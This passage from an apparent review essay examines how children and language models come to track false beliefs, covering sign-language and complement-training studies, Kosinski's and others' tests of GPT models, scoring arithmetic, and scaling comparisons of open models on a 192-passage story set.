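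With so few people, though, the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Four of the twelve homesigners and Spanish speakers passed the cookie test, and all four were Spanish speakers. If both groups were equally able, this would still happen about one time in seven. Language alone also doesn't easily explain the Spanish speakers' results, because half of them failed the cookie test after a lifetime of speaking Spanish. Gagne and Coppola suggest that schooling and contact with a wide range of people may also matter. Five of the six signers had taken the same kind of test ten years earlier and had not improved, which fits poorly with the progress that Pyers and Senghas saw on their picture task.

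### Whether grammar or talk about minds matters more

The psychologist Jill de Villiers argues that children learn to reason about false beliefs by mastering sentential complements, which are whole clauses used as the object of a verb. In "John thinks that the cat is in the basket", the clause after "thinks" is a complement, and it can be false while the whole sentence is true. An ordinary subordinate clause doesn't allow this, since "John relaxed after he fed the cat" implies that he did feed it. A plain picture of a cat in a basket can't show that the scene is only what John thinks. On de Villiers's account, mastering complements gives a child a way to represent a false belief, attribute it to a person and keep it separate from the facts.

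Children can learn the construction without already understanding beliefs. They can learn it from the verb "say", because they can hear what someone said and check whether it was true. De Villiers tests their grasp of it with short stories, such as one about a woman who says there is a bug in her cereal when it is really a raisin. When asked what the woman *said* was in her cereal, three-year-olds tend to name what was really there, although they have just heard what she said.

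De Villiers and Jennie Pyers followed 28 children for a year and found that the children mastered complements before they understood false beliefs, the reverse of what the researchers had expected. Training experiments give better evidence of cause, because researchers decide who learns what. In *The Influence of Language on Theory of Mind* (2003), Hale and Tager-Flusberg took 60 preschoolers who had failed tests of both false beliefs and complements, and randomly assigned them to training on complements, false beliefs, or relative clauses (as in "the boy who has the ball"). Training on complements improved scores on both complements and theory of mind. Training on false beliefs improved only theory of mind, and training on relative clauses did not improve theory of mind. Extra attention or practice with complex sentences therefore can't explain the result. However, complement training usually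 involves statements that turn out to be false, so it also gives children practice in separating what a person says from what is true.

De Villiers and de Villiers acknowledge that some other training studies failed to show a specific effect of complements. They also point out that successful training shows one way a child can learn, which may not be the usual way.

The main rival view is that children learn about minds from conversation, where people explain what others want, know and wrongly believe. *Family Correlates of False Belief Understanding in Early Childhood*, a meta-analysis of 93 studies, found a modest association between parents' talk about mental states and their children's false-belief scores, which held after adjustment for verbal ability. The late signers' remaining disadvantage after adjustment for grammar also fits this view. So do studies of Cantonese, which hardly marks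 complements. Children in Hong Kong did poorly on a complement test even at six, and mastering complements did not appear to be a prerequisite for understanding false beliefs.

A third possibility is that children learn to reason about beliefs mainly through general language ability. Farrar and colleagues reviewed 18 studies that measured both general language and complements, and ten favoured general language. Six of those ten concerned Cantonese or Korean, where the verb itself can indicate whether a belief is true, so the result may not apply to English.

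De Villiers and de Villiers tried to separate these influences by testing 258 children from low-income preschools in Texas and Florida at an average age of 4.6 and again at 5.1. At the second test, understanding of complements was the best language predictor of false-belief scores, with a standardised weight of 0.31 against 0.20 for vocabulary. But when they predicted these scores from the language scores six months earlier, vocabulary had the larger weight, at 0.26 against 0.14 for complements. They suggest that vocabulary helps children get started and complements matter more later. The figures fit that account but don't show that grammar is the cause.

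One study of preschoolers gives some support to the view that children learn about beliefs through conversation. Children whose preschools used an enriched curriculum, with books and exercises about emotions, averaged 9.25 out of 14 on the false-belief questions, compared with 7.63 for the others. The effects of conversation and grammar are hard to separate, because people talk about minds using complements, such as the clause "that it is raining" in "she thinks that it is raining". A study of 91 Australian children found that mothers' talk about mental states affected false-belief scores entirely through the children's mastery of complements.

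This dispute matters less for the byproduct argument than for psychology, since written text contains both the grammar and the talk about minds. Fiction may even be a better source than everyday speech in one respect, because stories are full of sentences about what a third person thinks. Children often hear "I think it's a dog", where "I think" means little more than "maybe". In one study of English-speaking four-year-olds, only their understanding of complements about a third person was related to their false-belief scores.

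### Evidence from infants

If infants understand false beliefs before they can talk, that understanding can't come from language. Researchers test infants by measuring where and how long they look. In one type of experiment, infants see an object moved while a character is away, and they look longer when the character returns and goes straight to the new place, as if surprised. In another, they look in advance towards the place where the character should wrongly expect the object to be. Tager-Flusberg reports that the first study to use this anticipatory looking found toddlers who looked at the correct place while giving the wrong answer aloud.

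Some psychologists conclude that infants already understand beliefs, and that the standard tasks are hard for them only because they have to select an answer and suppress what they know. Others think infants rely on a rule such as "people go to where they last saw something", which predicts the same looking behavior as an understanding of beliefs would. This rule is close to one of the shortcuts that researchers worry about in language models. Apperly and Butterfill take a middle position, proposing that infants track where a person last registered an object without representing a belief as something that can be false. On their account, infants should fail when a person is mistaken about what an object is rather than where it is.

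These findings are now in doubt because many laboratories have failed to reproduce them. De Villiers and de Villiers note that such failures often go unpublished, so the published record probably makes the effects look more reliable than they are. One study of 19 children found that anticipatory looking at 10.5 months was related to success on standard tasks at four and a half, but preschoolers' scores on looking tasks are not consistently related to their scores on spoken ones. This evidence is too weak to show that belief understanding comes before language. Nobody has shown that it doesn't, either, and Tager-Flusberg observed in 2011 that no one had given the Nicaraguan adults a looking task.

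### From children to models trained on text

The work on late signers and the training experiments make a good case that language helps people learn to reason about false beliefs. They cannot show that language is sufficient, because no child has language alone. The Nicaraguan homesigners had perception, social contact and a human brain but no shared language, and hearing children have all four.

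A model trained only on text comes close to that missing case. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) use such models to find out how much of people's performance the patterns of language alone could account for. The models performed worse than adults, even though they were trained on far more text than anyone reads in a lifetime. Trott and colleagues list experience of the physical world, social interaction and innate biology as possible reasons for the gap, and leave open which of them matters.

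If a text-only model tracks beliefs under good controls, text is enough to produce that behaviour, although children may acquire it differently. Failure would be less informative, because a larger network or a different design might still succeed with the same text.

The people who wrote a model's training text can see and have social lives, so the text describes what people perceive and how they react. For example, a story may state that Sam was out of the room and that she was annoyed to find the popcorn gone. If a model learns to track beliefs, it may be relying on a written record of the same perception and social experience that children have firsthand.

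## Tests of successive commercial models

In October 2022, language models did not appear to have learned to track beliefs from text. In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3, then one of the largest models, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They counted the answer to which GPT-3 assigned the highest probability as its choice.

The first collection, SocialIQA, has 1,954 questions about everyday situations. Each has three possible answers, so random guessing would get about 33% right. GPT-3 got 55% right, more than 30 percentage points below the human score. It often mixed up the people in a story. In one item, Aubrey is making extra money by babysitting Tracey's children, and the question is what Tracey will want to do next. GPT-3 chose saving up for a vacation, which is what Aubrey might want. The correct answer was letting Aubrey know that she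 is appreciated.

The second collection, ToMi, consists of computer-generated stories like that of Sally and Anne, with irrelevant events mixed in. It has 1,342 questions about beliefs, some of them about what one character thinks another believes. Each has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%, and GPT-3 reached 60% at best. It could follow the objects, however, scoring between 90% and 100% on 519 questions about where the object really was or had been at first.

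Sap and colleagues gave GPT-3 up to 24 solved ToMi examples before each question, but giving it more than four hardly helped. Its accuracy on true-belief questions peaked at four examples, apparently because it tended to name the object's latest location, which is correct only for true beliefs.

Sap and colleagues also compared three sizes of GPT-3. The two smaller models never exceeded 55% on the belief questions, so the gain from size was small, and they doubted that more scale was the best way to improve theory of mind. They suggested that the problem was the training text. Writers leave out what readers already know, and most passages follow one protagonist, so the text contains less about what other people think. Consistent with this, GPT-3 did 5 to 15 points better on SocialIQA questions about the main character than on those about other people.

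The scores were weaker evidence against scale than they appeared. Sap and colleagues themselves cite a result of 73% on SocialIQA for PaLM, a larger model from Google. And if belief tracking is a rare skill that only large models learn, one would expect small gains among the models of 2020, before the skill appears.

### Kosinski's first results

Four months later, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) reported that newer versions of GPT-3 did far better. OpenAI sold GPT-3 in several sizes and released updated versions of the largest, called davinci. Kosinski tested six GPT-3 models, the older GPT-1 and GPT-2, and Bloom, an open model about as large as davinci.

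Research assistants who didn't know Kosinski's hypothesis wrote 20 unexpected-contents tasks and 20 unexpected-transfer tasks. Each task consisted of a false-belief story and a reversed version with the two contents or places swapped. After each version, the model had to complete three sentences, one about the facts and two about the character's belief. He counted a task as solved only if all six completions were right.

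He used two belief sentences because he worried that one of them, "She believes that the bag is full of", gave the answer away. A model might take this explicit mention of a belief as a hint that the belief is wrong. The other sentence had an implicit cue, saying that Sam is delighted to have found the bag because she loves eating something. The November 2022 version of GPT-3, davinci-003, assigned the correct word, "chocolate", a probability of 99% after the explicit cue and 82% after the implicit one.

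Models with up to 6.7 billion parameters solved almost none of the tasks. Bloom and the first davinci solved about 30%, and davinci-002, from January 2022, solved 70%. The newest version tested, davinci-003, solved every transfer task and 85% of the contents tasks, or 93% overall. Kosinski compared this with the performance of nine-year-old children.

He ran two further checks on single stories. In the first, he extended the story of John's cat and measured davinci-003's predictions after every sentence. The probability that John would look in the basket fell to 10% when Mark moved the cat to the box while John watched. It rose again when John put the cat back, and stayed high when Mark moved the cat while John was away. In the second, he shuffled the words of a story 10,000 times. Davinci-003 then gave the right set of three completions only 3% of the time for the popcorn story and 11% for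 the cat story. Choosing between the two words at random would give 12.5%. Word counts therefore don't explain its success, although shuffling also destroys every shortcut that depends on the order of events.

The main weakness was that none of the 40 scored tasks had a true-belief control.

### How stricter tests lowered the scores

Kosinski revised the study several times. In a later version, *Theory of Mind Might Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), each task has eight stories: the false-belief story, three true-belief controls, and the reversed versions of all four. The model completes two sentences per story, one about the facts and one about the belief, and must get all 16 right to solve the task. Kosinski also added ChatGPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, bringing the total to 11 models. The journal version, published in November 2024, reports the same scores under a title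 that no longer mentions emergence.

| Model, with Kosinski's date | Parameters | Tasks solved, February 2023 (6 completions) | Tasks solved, final version (16 completions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1, GPT-2 and the smaller GPT-3 models (2018–2020) | up to 6.7 billion | almost none | 0% |
| GPT-3 davinci-001 (May 2020) | 175 billion (estimate) | about 30% | 0% |
| Bloom (July 2022) | 176 billion | about 30% | 0% (implied) |
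| GPT-3 davinci-002 (January 2022) | 175 billion (estimate) | 70% | 0% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 (November 2022) | 175 billion (estimate) | 93% | 20% |
| ChatGPT-3.5-turbo (March 2023) | 175 billion (estimate) | not tested | 20% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | unknown | not tested | 75% |

All of the models in the table are now several generations old, so their results don't show what current systems can do. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) reports that by March 2025 commercial models were improving steadily and scoring at or above the human average on some standard tests.

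The later version of the study shows how each change affected davinci-003's score. The model solved 90% of the original tasks, 60% after Kosinski corrected the stories on reviewers' advice, and 20% when the scoring also included the controls. GPT-4's score fell much less, from 95% in an earlier version of the study to 75% in the later one. The January 2022 model, which had seemed to match seven-year-olds, solved none of the tasks in the later version.

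Kosinski equates GPT-4's 75% with the performance of six-year-olds, but the comparison is rough. In February he had equated 70% with seven-year-olds, using a different source for the children's scores. In the meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues, children on average answer three quarters of false-belief questions correctly before they turn five. The scoring was also stricter for GPT-4, which failed a task if it got any of 16 completions wrong, while a child typically answers one or two questions about a story and can guess.

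### What all-or-nothing scoring does to the curve

Suppose that a model gets each completion right with probability *a*, and that a mistake on one makes a mistake on another no more likely. The probability that it solves a whole task is then *a*¹⁶. To solve 20% of the tasks, it needs

*a* = 0.20^(1/16) = 0.904

and to solve 75% it needs

*a* = 0.75^(1/16) = 0.982

On this assumption, the score nearly quadrupled between davinci-003 and GPT-4, while accuracy on single completions rose by less than eight percentage points. The next table relates the two measures for the February 2023 scoring and the final version.

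| Accuracy on each completion | Tasks solved if 6 must be right | Tasks solved if 16 must be right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing between two words) | 1.6% | 0.002% |
| 75% | 18% | 1% |
| 85% | 38% | 7% |
| 90% | 53% | 19% |
| 95% | 74% | 44% |
| 98% | 89% | 72% |

A score of zero is particularly hard to interpret. A model that answered individual questions correctly three quarters of the time would solve an average of 1% of the tasks, so it would solve none of the 40 about two times in three. The zeros in the final version therefore don't show that the older models had no ability to track beliefs.

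The same arithmetic helps to explain why the scores fell. When davinci-003 solved 60% of the corrected tasks, each task required only four completions, which implies an accuracy of 88% on each completion. At that accuracy, it would solve 13% of tasks with 16 completions. It actually solved 20%, so the extra completions alone can account for its lower score after the controls were added. Davinci-002 had solved 70% of tasks with six completions, which implies an accuracy of 94% on each and a score of 39% with 16 completions, but it solved none. The corrected stories and the controls must have exposed errors that the first test missed.

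This matters for a wider dispute about whether abilities emerge suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness may come from how ability is measured. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument, scores on all-or-nothing measures such as exact match jump, while underlying measures, such as the probability a model gives to the right token, improve smoothly and predictably with scale.

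Kosinski's final score counts a task as solved only if all 16 completions are correct, so a gradual improvement could easily produce the sudden rise from 0% to 75%. The improvement still isn't trivial. If errors are independent, solving 20% of the tasks takes 90.4% accuracy per completion and solving 75% takes 98.2%, a drop from one mistake in ten completions to one in 55. Half of the completions concern the facts of the story, which models find easier. If a model always got those right, its accuracy on the other half, which test its understanding of beliefs, would have to rise from 82% to 96%, a gain of 14 points.

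However, the assumption that mistakes are independent is doubtful. The 16 completions in a task share their characters, objects and wording, so one confusing phrase can cause several mistakes. A model that uses a shortcut also makes systematic mistakes. If it always answers as though the characters are wrong, for example, it fails every control. When mistakes cluster within tasks, a model can solve the same number of tasks with lower overall accuracy. At the extreme, GPT-4 could have got everything right in 30 tasks and everything wrong in the other ten, for an accuracy of 75%. With a single mistake in each of those ten, its accuracy would have been 98.4%. The published percentages are compatible with both. Kosinski put the models' responses to the February tasks online, so readers can calculate each model's accuracy on those tasks without assuming independence.

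The cause of the rise is also a separate question from whether it was sudden. Belief tracking could be a byproduct of next-word prediction and still improve a little with every new model. The scoring calculation does undermine the impression that GPT-4 had an ability its predecessors entirely lacked.

Kosinski allowed that the models might have solved the tasks by exploiting unknown patterns in language. He called that explanation "quite extraordinary", because it would mean that psychologists had overlooked the patterns for decades and that children might be using them too. His claim seems too strong, because patterns that help a model trained on billions of sentences need not be ones a four-year-old could learn, and a shortcut such as assuming the character is wrong is not mysterious. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, welcomed his controls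 but asked him to test other explanations, such as associative learning.

### Irony, hints and faux pas

A false-belief task covers only a small part of theory of mind. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) used five tests. These tested whether a respondent can understand false beliefs, recognise irony, understand a hint, notice a faux pas, and explain behaviour such as misdirection, in a test called strange stories. They gave each test to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, an open chat model from Meta, in 15 separate chats, and compared the answers with those of 250 people, about 50 per test. Follow-up experiments brought the number of people to 1,907.

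To guard against contamination, Strachan and colleagues wrote new items for the four tests whose original items were public. GPT-4 did about as well on the new items as on the old ones, so it was probably not just repeating answers from its training text.

On the false-belief test, all three models and nearly all the people gave perfect answers, including GPT-3.5, which solved only 20% of the tasks in Kosinski's study. The two results needn't conflict, since Strachan and colleagues averaged the scores on single items, while Kosinski required 16 correct completions in a row. But a phrase such as "human level" means little without the details of the test. When Strachan and colleagues altered the stories, for example by making the containers transparent as the psychologist Tomer Ullman had done, the GPT models did badly. But the 757 people who took this version also failed on half of the alterations.

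The other tests separated the models more clearly:

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | at ceiling, like people | at ceiling, like people | at ceiling, like people |
| Irony | above people | below | below |
| Hinting | above people | no clear difference | below |
| Strange stories | above people | no clear difference | below |
| Faux pas | below | far below | above people |

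GPT-4's lead over people was clear on strange stories but only just statistically significant on irony and hinting.

In one story from the faux pas test, Jill has put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa comes round and calls them horrible. The last question is whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new. The right answer is no, as it is for every story in the test. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 recognised that Jill would be hurt, but usually replied that the story didn't give enough information to tell what Lisa knew. They said that the speaker in a story did know in only two of their 349 responses.

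Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations: the GPT models might have failed to work out what Lisa knew, thought of several possibilities without being able to rank them, or reached the right conclusion but been too cautious to commit to it. To find out, they asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then answered every item correctly, which supports the third explanation. They suggest that this caution comes from the measures that keep such models from making unfounded claims. If so, GPT-4's low score was partly a result of how OpenAI had modified the model, and was weak evidence of whether it could track what Lisa knew.

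LLaMA2's excellent score, by contrast, overstated its ability. When Strachan and colleagues varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, the model's advantage disappeared. They think it may have been biased towards saying that people don't know things, which would earn full marks on a test where the speaker never knows.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Nesting mental states inside one another also makes the tests harder. A question about what Anna thinks is first-order, one about what Anna thinks Ben believes is second-order, and so on. For *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) wrote new questions of this kind by hand and gave them to five models and a group of adults. Overall, GPT-4 performed at the adult level, and Flan-PaLM, a version of Google's PaLM further trained on instructions, came close. On sixth-order questions,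 GPT-4 did better than the adults.

Street and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, conclude that the best models have developed a "generalised capacity" for theory of mind. GPT-4 did better than people on sixth-order questions, but this is weaker evidence for their conclusion than it may seem. Adults find such questions hard largely because they lose track of who thinks what about whom, while a language model can refer back to every word of the story as it answers. GPT-4's advantage could therefore come from something like a better memory rather than a better grasp of minds. But remembering the words isn't enough to answer correctly, so the result is hard to reconcile with the view that GPT-4 had learned only the plot of the Sally and Anne story.

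The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Chen and colleagues in which larger models did better than smaller ones, but GPT-4 still scored about ten percentage points below people on every task. Together, the studies in this section support the claim that by 2023 the best commercial model could answer many new questions about beliefs correctly, including Kosinski's controls most of the time, but they don't support a single figure for how close it came to human performance.

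### Whether size explains the improvement

Kosinski wrote in February 2023 that performance "clearly grows" with the models' complexity and publication date. Others have attributed his results to the models' size. *Making sense of transformer success* reports that models with fewer than 100 billion parameters showed no theory of mind, and that GPT-3.5, with 175 billion, was comparable to a three-year-old. It reports that GPT-4, which it says has over a trillion parameters, was comparable to a seven-year-old, but OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size.

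In his February results, scores rose from about 30% to 70% to 93% across the three versions of davinci, all with an estimated 175 billion parameters. If the estimates are right, something other than parameter count produced that rise. The same holds for the final version of the study, in which davinci-002 solved no tasks and davinci-003, at the same estimated size, solved 20%. Only the improvement from davinci-003 to GPT-4 could be due to a larger network, but the study can't show that it was because GPT-4's size is undisclosed.

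The best evidence in Kosinski's study that size improves performance comes from comparing the first-generation GPT-3 models. In the February version, davinci-001 solved about 30% of the tasks and the smaller models solved almost none. These models have more in common with one another than with GPT-4, so size is a plausible explanation for the difference. But in the final version they all score zero. They may still differ on single completions, since a score of zero would hide such a difference.

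Bloom could provide a useful test because it has 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3, and a different developer. If it solved nothing, parameter count alone would not be enough for success on these tasks. However, its score is uncertain. In the February 2023 version of the paper, Kosinski reported that Bloom solved about 30% of the tasks, level with davinci-001. In the final version, Kosinski gives no separate figure for Bloom but states that the older models, up to 2022, solved no tasks, which implies a score of zero. One supplementary chart also labels the model BLOOMz, the name of a variant with post-training on instructions, so it isn't entirely clear which of the two Kosinski tested.

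Either way, the result agrees with the comparison between the davinci versions. A network of about 175 billion parameters solved either none of the final tasks or a fifth of them, depending on how its developers had trained it. A large network may still be necessary, even if it isn't sufficient. Bloom also learned from text in many languages, and a model of the same size trained on more English might have done better.

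Successive commercial models usually differ in training data and post-training as well as size, and any of these could raise scores on belief tests. Hu and colleagues find across the literature that size, post-training and worked examples in the prompt all seem to affect performance. Street and colleagues also think their results reflect an interaction between size and post-training. But Sap and colleagues got similar SocialIQA scores when they replaced GPT-3 with InstructGPT, an early post-trained version of it, so post-training doesn't always help.

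Studies of closed models are also hard to replicate, because a company can change or withdraw a model at any time. Strachan and colleagues therefore included LLaMA2, whose developer has published its parameters, so anyone can run the same version again.

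## Comparisons of open models whose size is known

Open models allow a better test of how much size contributes, because their parameter counts are public and researchers can look up the probability they give to any word. Many belong to families whose members have similar designs and training methods but different sizes. A few developers also publish the training text, so researchers can check whether it contains the test questions. Two large comparisons of open models appeared in early 2026, and both used the same set of stories.

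### The 192 passages

Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote the stories for *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, a study of GPT-3. There are 12 scenarios. In each, the main character puts an object in one place and a second character moves it to another. Each scenario has 16 versions, which combine four choices:

- **Knowledge state.** The main character is away during the move (false belief) or watches it (true belief).
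- **Cue.** The last sentence names the belief ("Sean thinks the book is in the...") or only an action ("Sean goes to get the book from the...").
- **First mention.** The passage mentions either the original or the final location first.
- **Latest mention.** The passage mentions either the original or the final location last.

This gives 192 passages, each mentioning both locations twice. Half are true-belief controls, so a model that always names the original location gets exactly half right. A model that always names the location mentioned last also gets exactly half right.

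In the scenario, Sean puts a book in a box and picks up a sweater from a basket. In the false-belief version, he goes to the kitchen, and Anna moves the book to the basket while he is away. In the true-belief version, he watches her move it and then goes to the kitchen. In both versions he comes back wanting to read, and the passage stops just before the name of a location. The right answer is the basket if he saw Anna move the book and the box if he didn't.

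The researchers compare the two locations with a measure called log-odds:

log-odds = ln *p*(original location) − ln *p*(final location)

A positive value means the model favors the original location, which is correct when the belief is false. When the belief is true, the value should be negative.

Suppose a model gives "box" a probability of 0.30 and "basket" 0.10 when Sean was away during the move. The log-odds of "box" over "basket" are ln 3, or 1.10, and the model gets this passage right. When Sean watched the move, suppose it gives "box" 0.24 and "basket" 0.16, which lowers the log-odds to 0.41. The odds have halved in response to what Sean saw, but "box" is still more probable, so the model gets this passage wrong. A model can therefore be sensitive to a character's knowledge and still have an accuracy close to guessing, which is why the studies report both sensitivity and accuracy.

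For comparison, Trott and colleagues recruited 1,156 people online, each of whom read one passage and supplied the missing word. The researchers excluded all but 613, mostly for wrongly answering a question about where the object was at the start or the end. The remaining participants were right 82.7% of the time, while GPT-3 (davinci-002) was right on 74.5% of the passages. The same model solved none of the tasks in the final version of Kosinski's study.

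The human score depends heavily on who is excluded. It was 55.8% with everyone included and 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3, when the only answers excluded were those that named neither location. Three quarters of the wrong answers to the check questions also named neither location, which suggests that those participants weren't paying attention. The 82.7% figure is probably the best estimate for attentive readers, but it describes people who had shown that they followed the story.

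The 2022 study also compared GPT-3 models of different sizes. The smallest, with roughly 350 million parameters, did no better than guessing. The largest base model got 60.4% right, and a post-trained version of the same estimated size got 73.4% under slightly different scoring. Kosinski's study also found very different scores for two models of the same estimated size.

### How much accuracy rises with size

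In 2026, Trott and colleagues gave the same passages to 41 models from five families: EleutherAI's Pythia, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2, Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Twenty-one of the models had also been trained to follow instructions.

The models' average accuracy was 56.4%. Random guessing on 192 passages would score between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time, so the average model was barely distinguishable from guessing. The best model, OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, scored 74.5%, the same as GPT-3, with less than a tenth of GPT-3's estimated parameters.

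To test for sensitivity, the researchers predicted each model's log-odds from the cue, the order of mention and the scenario. They then added the character's knowledge state and checked whether the prediction improved. It clearly did for 14 of the 41 models (34%), and for all 14 the log-odds moved in the right direction. Because the researchers were testing 41 models at once, they required stronger evidence for each, so some of the other 27 may be weakly sensitive.

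They then tested whether a model's number of parameters, number of training tokens and instruction tuning predict its accuracy. Only the number of parameters had a reliable effect of its own. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with about 8 percentage points more accuracy, with a standard error of 2 points. Together, the three properties explained only 44% of the differences between models. For instance, OLMo 2 13B did better than the larger OLMo 2 32B.

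The amount of training text may still matter, even though the number of training tokens showed no separate effect. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested some of the same models and found that Pythia performed at chance at every size, up to 12 billion parameters. OLMo 2 13B is about as large as the biggest Pythia model but was trained on roughly 17 times as much text. They concluded that size helps only when a model has also had enough text. The comparison shows that 12 billion parameters aren't enough on their own, but it can't isolate the effect of the amount of text because the two families differ in other ways, including which texts their developers chose.

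The sentence-completion format might also have disadvantaged the instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to answer questions. But when Trott and colleagues turned the last sentence into a question, their average accuracy rose only from 59.4% to 62%, and the best models didn't improve.

An appendix covers seven more models: versions of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with 70 or 72 billion parameters, and versions of Mixtral 8x7B. All seven were sensitive to the character's knowledge, compared with a third of the main sample. But their accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%, so none beat OLMo 2 13B.

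If scores kept rising by 8 points with each tenfold increase in size, a model ten times as large as OLMo 2 13B would match people. The 70-billion-parameter models are more than five times as large but score no higher. This comparison is slightly skewed because OLMo 2 13B was the best of 41 models, so it probably does unusually well for its size. Still, these results give no reason to expect the trend to continue smoothly upwards.

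### Whether the models' probabilities account for people's answers

The models' lower accuracy suggests that people use something the models lack. Trott and colleagues tested this more directly by asking whether a model's probabilities contain everything about a character's knowledge that influences people's answers. The test has four steps:

1. Record whether each person named the original or the final location.
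2. Predict these answers from the language model's log-odds for the same passage, together with the cue and the order of mention.
3. Add the character's knowledge state, and predict the answers again.
4. Compare how well the two predictions fit.

A model's log-odds could be 0.4 both for a passage in which Sean watched the move and for one in which he was away. If people mostly answer "basket" for the first and "box" for the second, the log-odds can't explain the difference, so knowing what Sean saw improves the prediction in step 3. It wouldn't improve the prediction if the log-odds already reflected all the relevant information.

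The researchers measured the improvement with a likelihood ratio statistic, which would exceed 3.84 only one time in twenty if the added information were useless. The statistic ranged from 123.6 to 195.4 for the 41 models and from 117.6 to 174.5 for the larger models in the appendix. No model came close to accounting for the whole effect of a character's knowledge on people's responses.

Trott and colleagues conclude that the statistics of language, as these models capture them, can produce some sensitivity to beliefs, but less than people have. The restriction to these models is important because a model that makes many more mistakes than people will almost inevitably fail this test, whatever causes them.

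The log-odds of larger models did track people's answers more closely from passage to passage. The best model, an instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 13B, explained 26% of the variation in those answers. Across models, the share explained rose by about 9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters.

### Better on false beliefs, worse on true ones

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 models with between 270 million and 70 billion parameters on the same 192 passages. They included newer families such as OLMo 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. They used a regression to predict whether an answer is correct from the model's size, its type of post-training, the character's knowledge state, the cue, and every combination of these.

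They report that every additional billion parameters raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.05. At that rate, a model that gets 60% right would get 71% right with ten billion more parameters. But larger models did better only on false-belief passages, and did worse on true-belief ones. Adults also find the true-belief passages slightly harder, but the difference is much smaller for them.

The 0.05 figure may overstate the overall benefit of size. In a regression with this many combinations, the coefficient for size normally describes one baseline condition. Here that seems to be base models reading false-belief passages that end with "thinks", the condition where size helps most.

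Their results for the OLMo 2 base models show more clearly what changes with size. The table gives the share of passages for which the model preferred the original location, calculated from the accuracy figures for each condition, which were measured on 48 passages at the end of the main training stage.

| Condition | Ideal share | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character was away, "thinks" | 100% | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
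| Character was away, action verb | 100% | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| Character watched, "thinks" | 0% | 25% | 31% | 81% | 65% |
| Character watched, action verb | 0% | 23% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| Accuracy over all passages | 100% | 52% | 57% | 64% | 73% |

Larger models prefer the original location more often, regardless of what the character saw. Averaged over the four conditions, the two smaller models prefer it in about a quarter of cases, the 13B model in 60% and the 32B model in 68%. This shift raises false-belief scores and lowers true-belief scores by the same amount, so it leaves overall accuracy unchanged. A model could acquire this tendency by learning that in these stories a character usually leaves, somebody moves the object, and the character comes back and looks in the wrong place. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect that the 32B model has learned the general structure of the test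 in this way.

The larger models also better distinguish a character who was away from one who watched. The difference between those conditions, averaged over the two cues, is 3 percentage points for the 1B model, 15 for the 7B, 28 for the 13B and 46 for the 32B. Accuracy on the full set of passages can rise only through this change, and it rose from 52% to 73%. On the false-belief passages alone, accuracy rose from 27% to 91%, and a researcher without true-belief controls would have credited the whole gain to belief tracking.

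The scores of individual models are less reliable than the trend. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that OLMo 2 32B did better than the 13B model, whereas Trott and colleagues found the reverse and gave the 13B model a score about ten points higher. The two groups tested copies saved at different points in training and calculated the probability of a word slightly differently, which may explain the disagreement.

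### What the verb "thinks" does

The table also shows that the results depend heavily on the last verb. When the character watched the move, OLMo 2 13B preferred the original location in 10% of passages with an action verb and 81% of otherwise identical passages with "thinks".

Trott and colleagues had already noticed this in GPT-3, which leaned towards the original location after "thinks" and the final one after an action verb. In the 2026 study, they also found it in people. The odds that a person named the original location were about 2.8 times as high with "thinks" as with an action verb, compared with about 2.9 times for the median model. Models therefore seem able to learn from text alone how people respond to the verb, but a character's knowledge affected people more strongly than it affected any of the 41 models.

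"Think" is a non-factive verb, so "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" can be true even if Bo stayed at home, whereas "know" is factive, so "Alex knows that Bo went to the store" implies that Bo went. A speaker who is sure that Bo went and that Alex is aware of it would normally say "knows", so "thinks" hints that the speaker is unsure or believes that Alex is wrong. Linguists call such a hint an anti-presupposition. If writers mostly use "thinks" when a belief is uncertain or mistaken, a model trained on their text can learn to predict a mistaken belief after the word.

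On this account, the true-belief passages that end with "thinks" are slightly odd. Readers already know that Sean saw Anna move the book, so "Sean knows the book is in the basket" would be more natural. Some readers may take the odd wording as a sign that Sean is mistaken, much as Schidelko and Rakoczy suggest that children suspect a trick when a question about a true belief is too easy. An error on these passages is therefore weaker evidence of a failure to track beliefs than an error on the passages with action verbs.

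That explanation doesn't account for all the errors. Rivière and colleagues changed the last sentence so that it was about the character who had moved the object. In one story, Marta moves the wine from the garage to the fridge herself, so she knows where it is. When the last sentence began "Marta thinks", OLMo 2 13B still tended to prefer the original location. This tendency was stronger when the other character, David, had been out of the room. His absence has no bearing on what Marta believes, so a reader who kept track of who saw what shouldn't make this second error, whichever verb the sentence uses.

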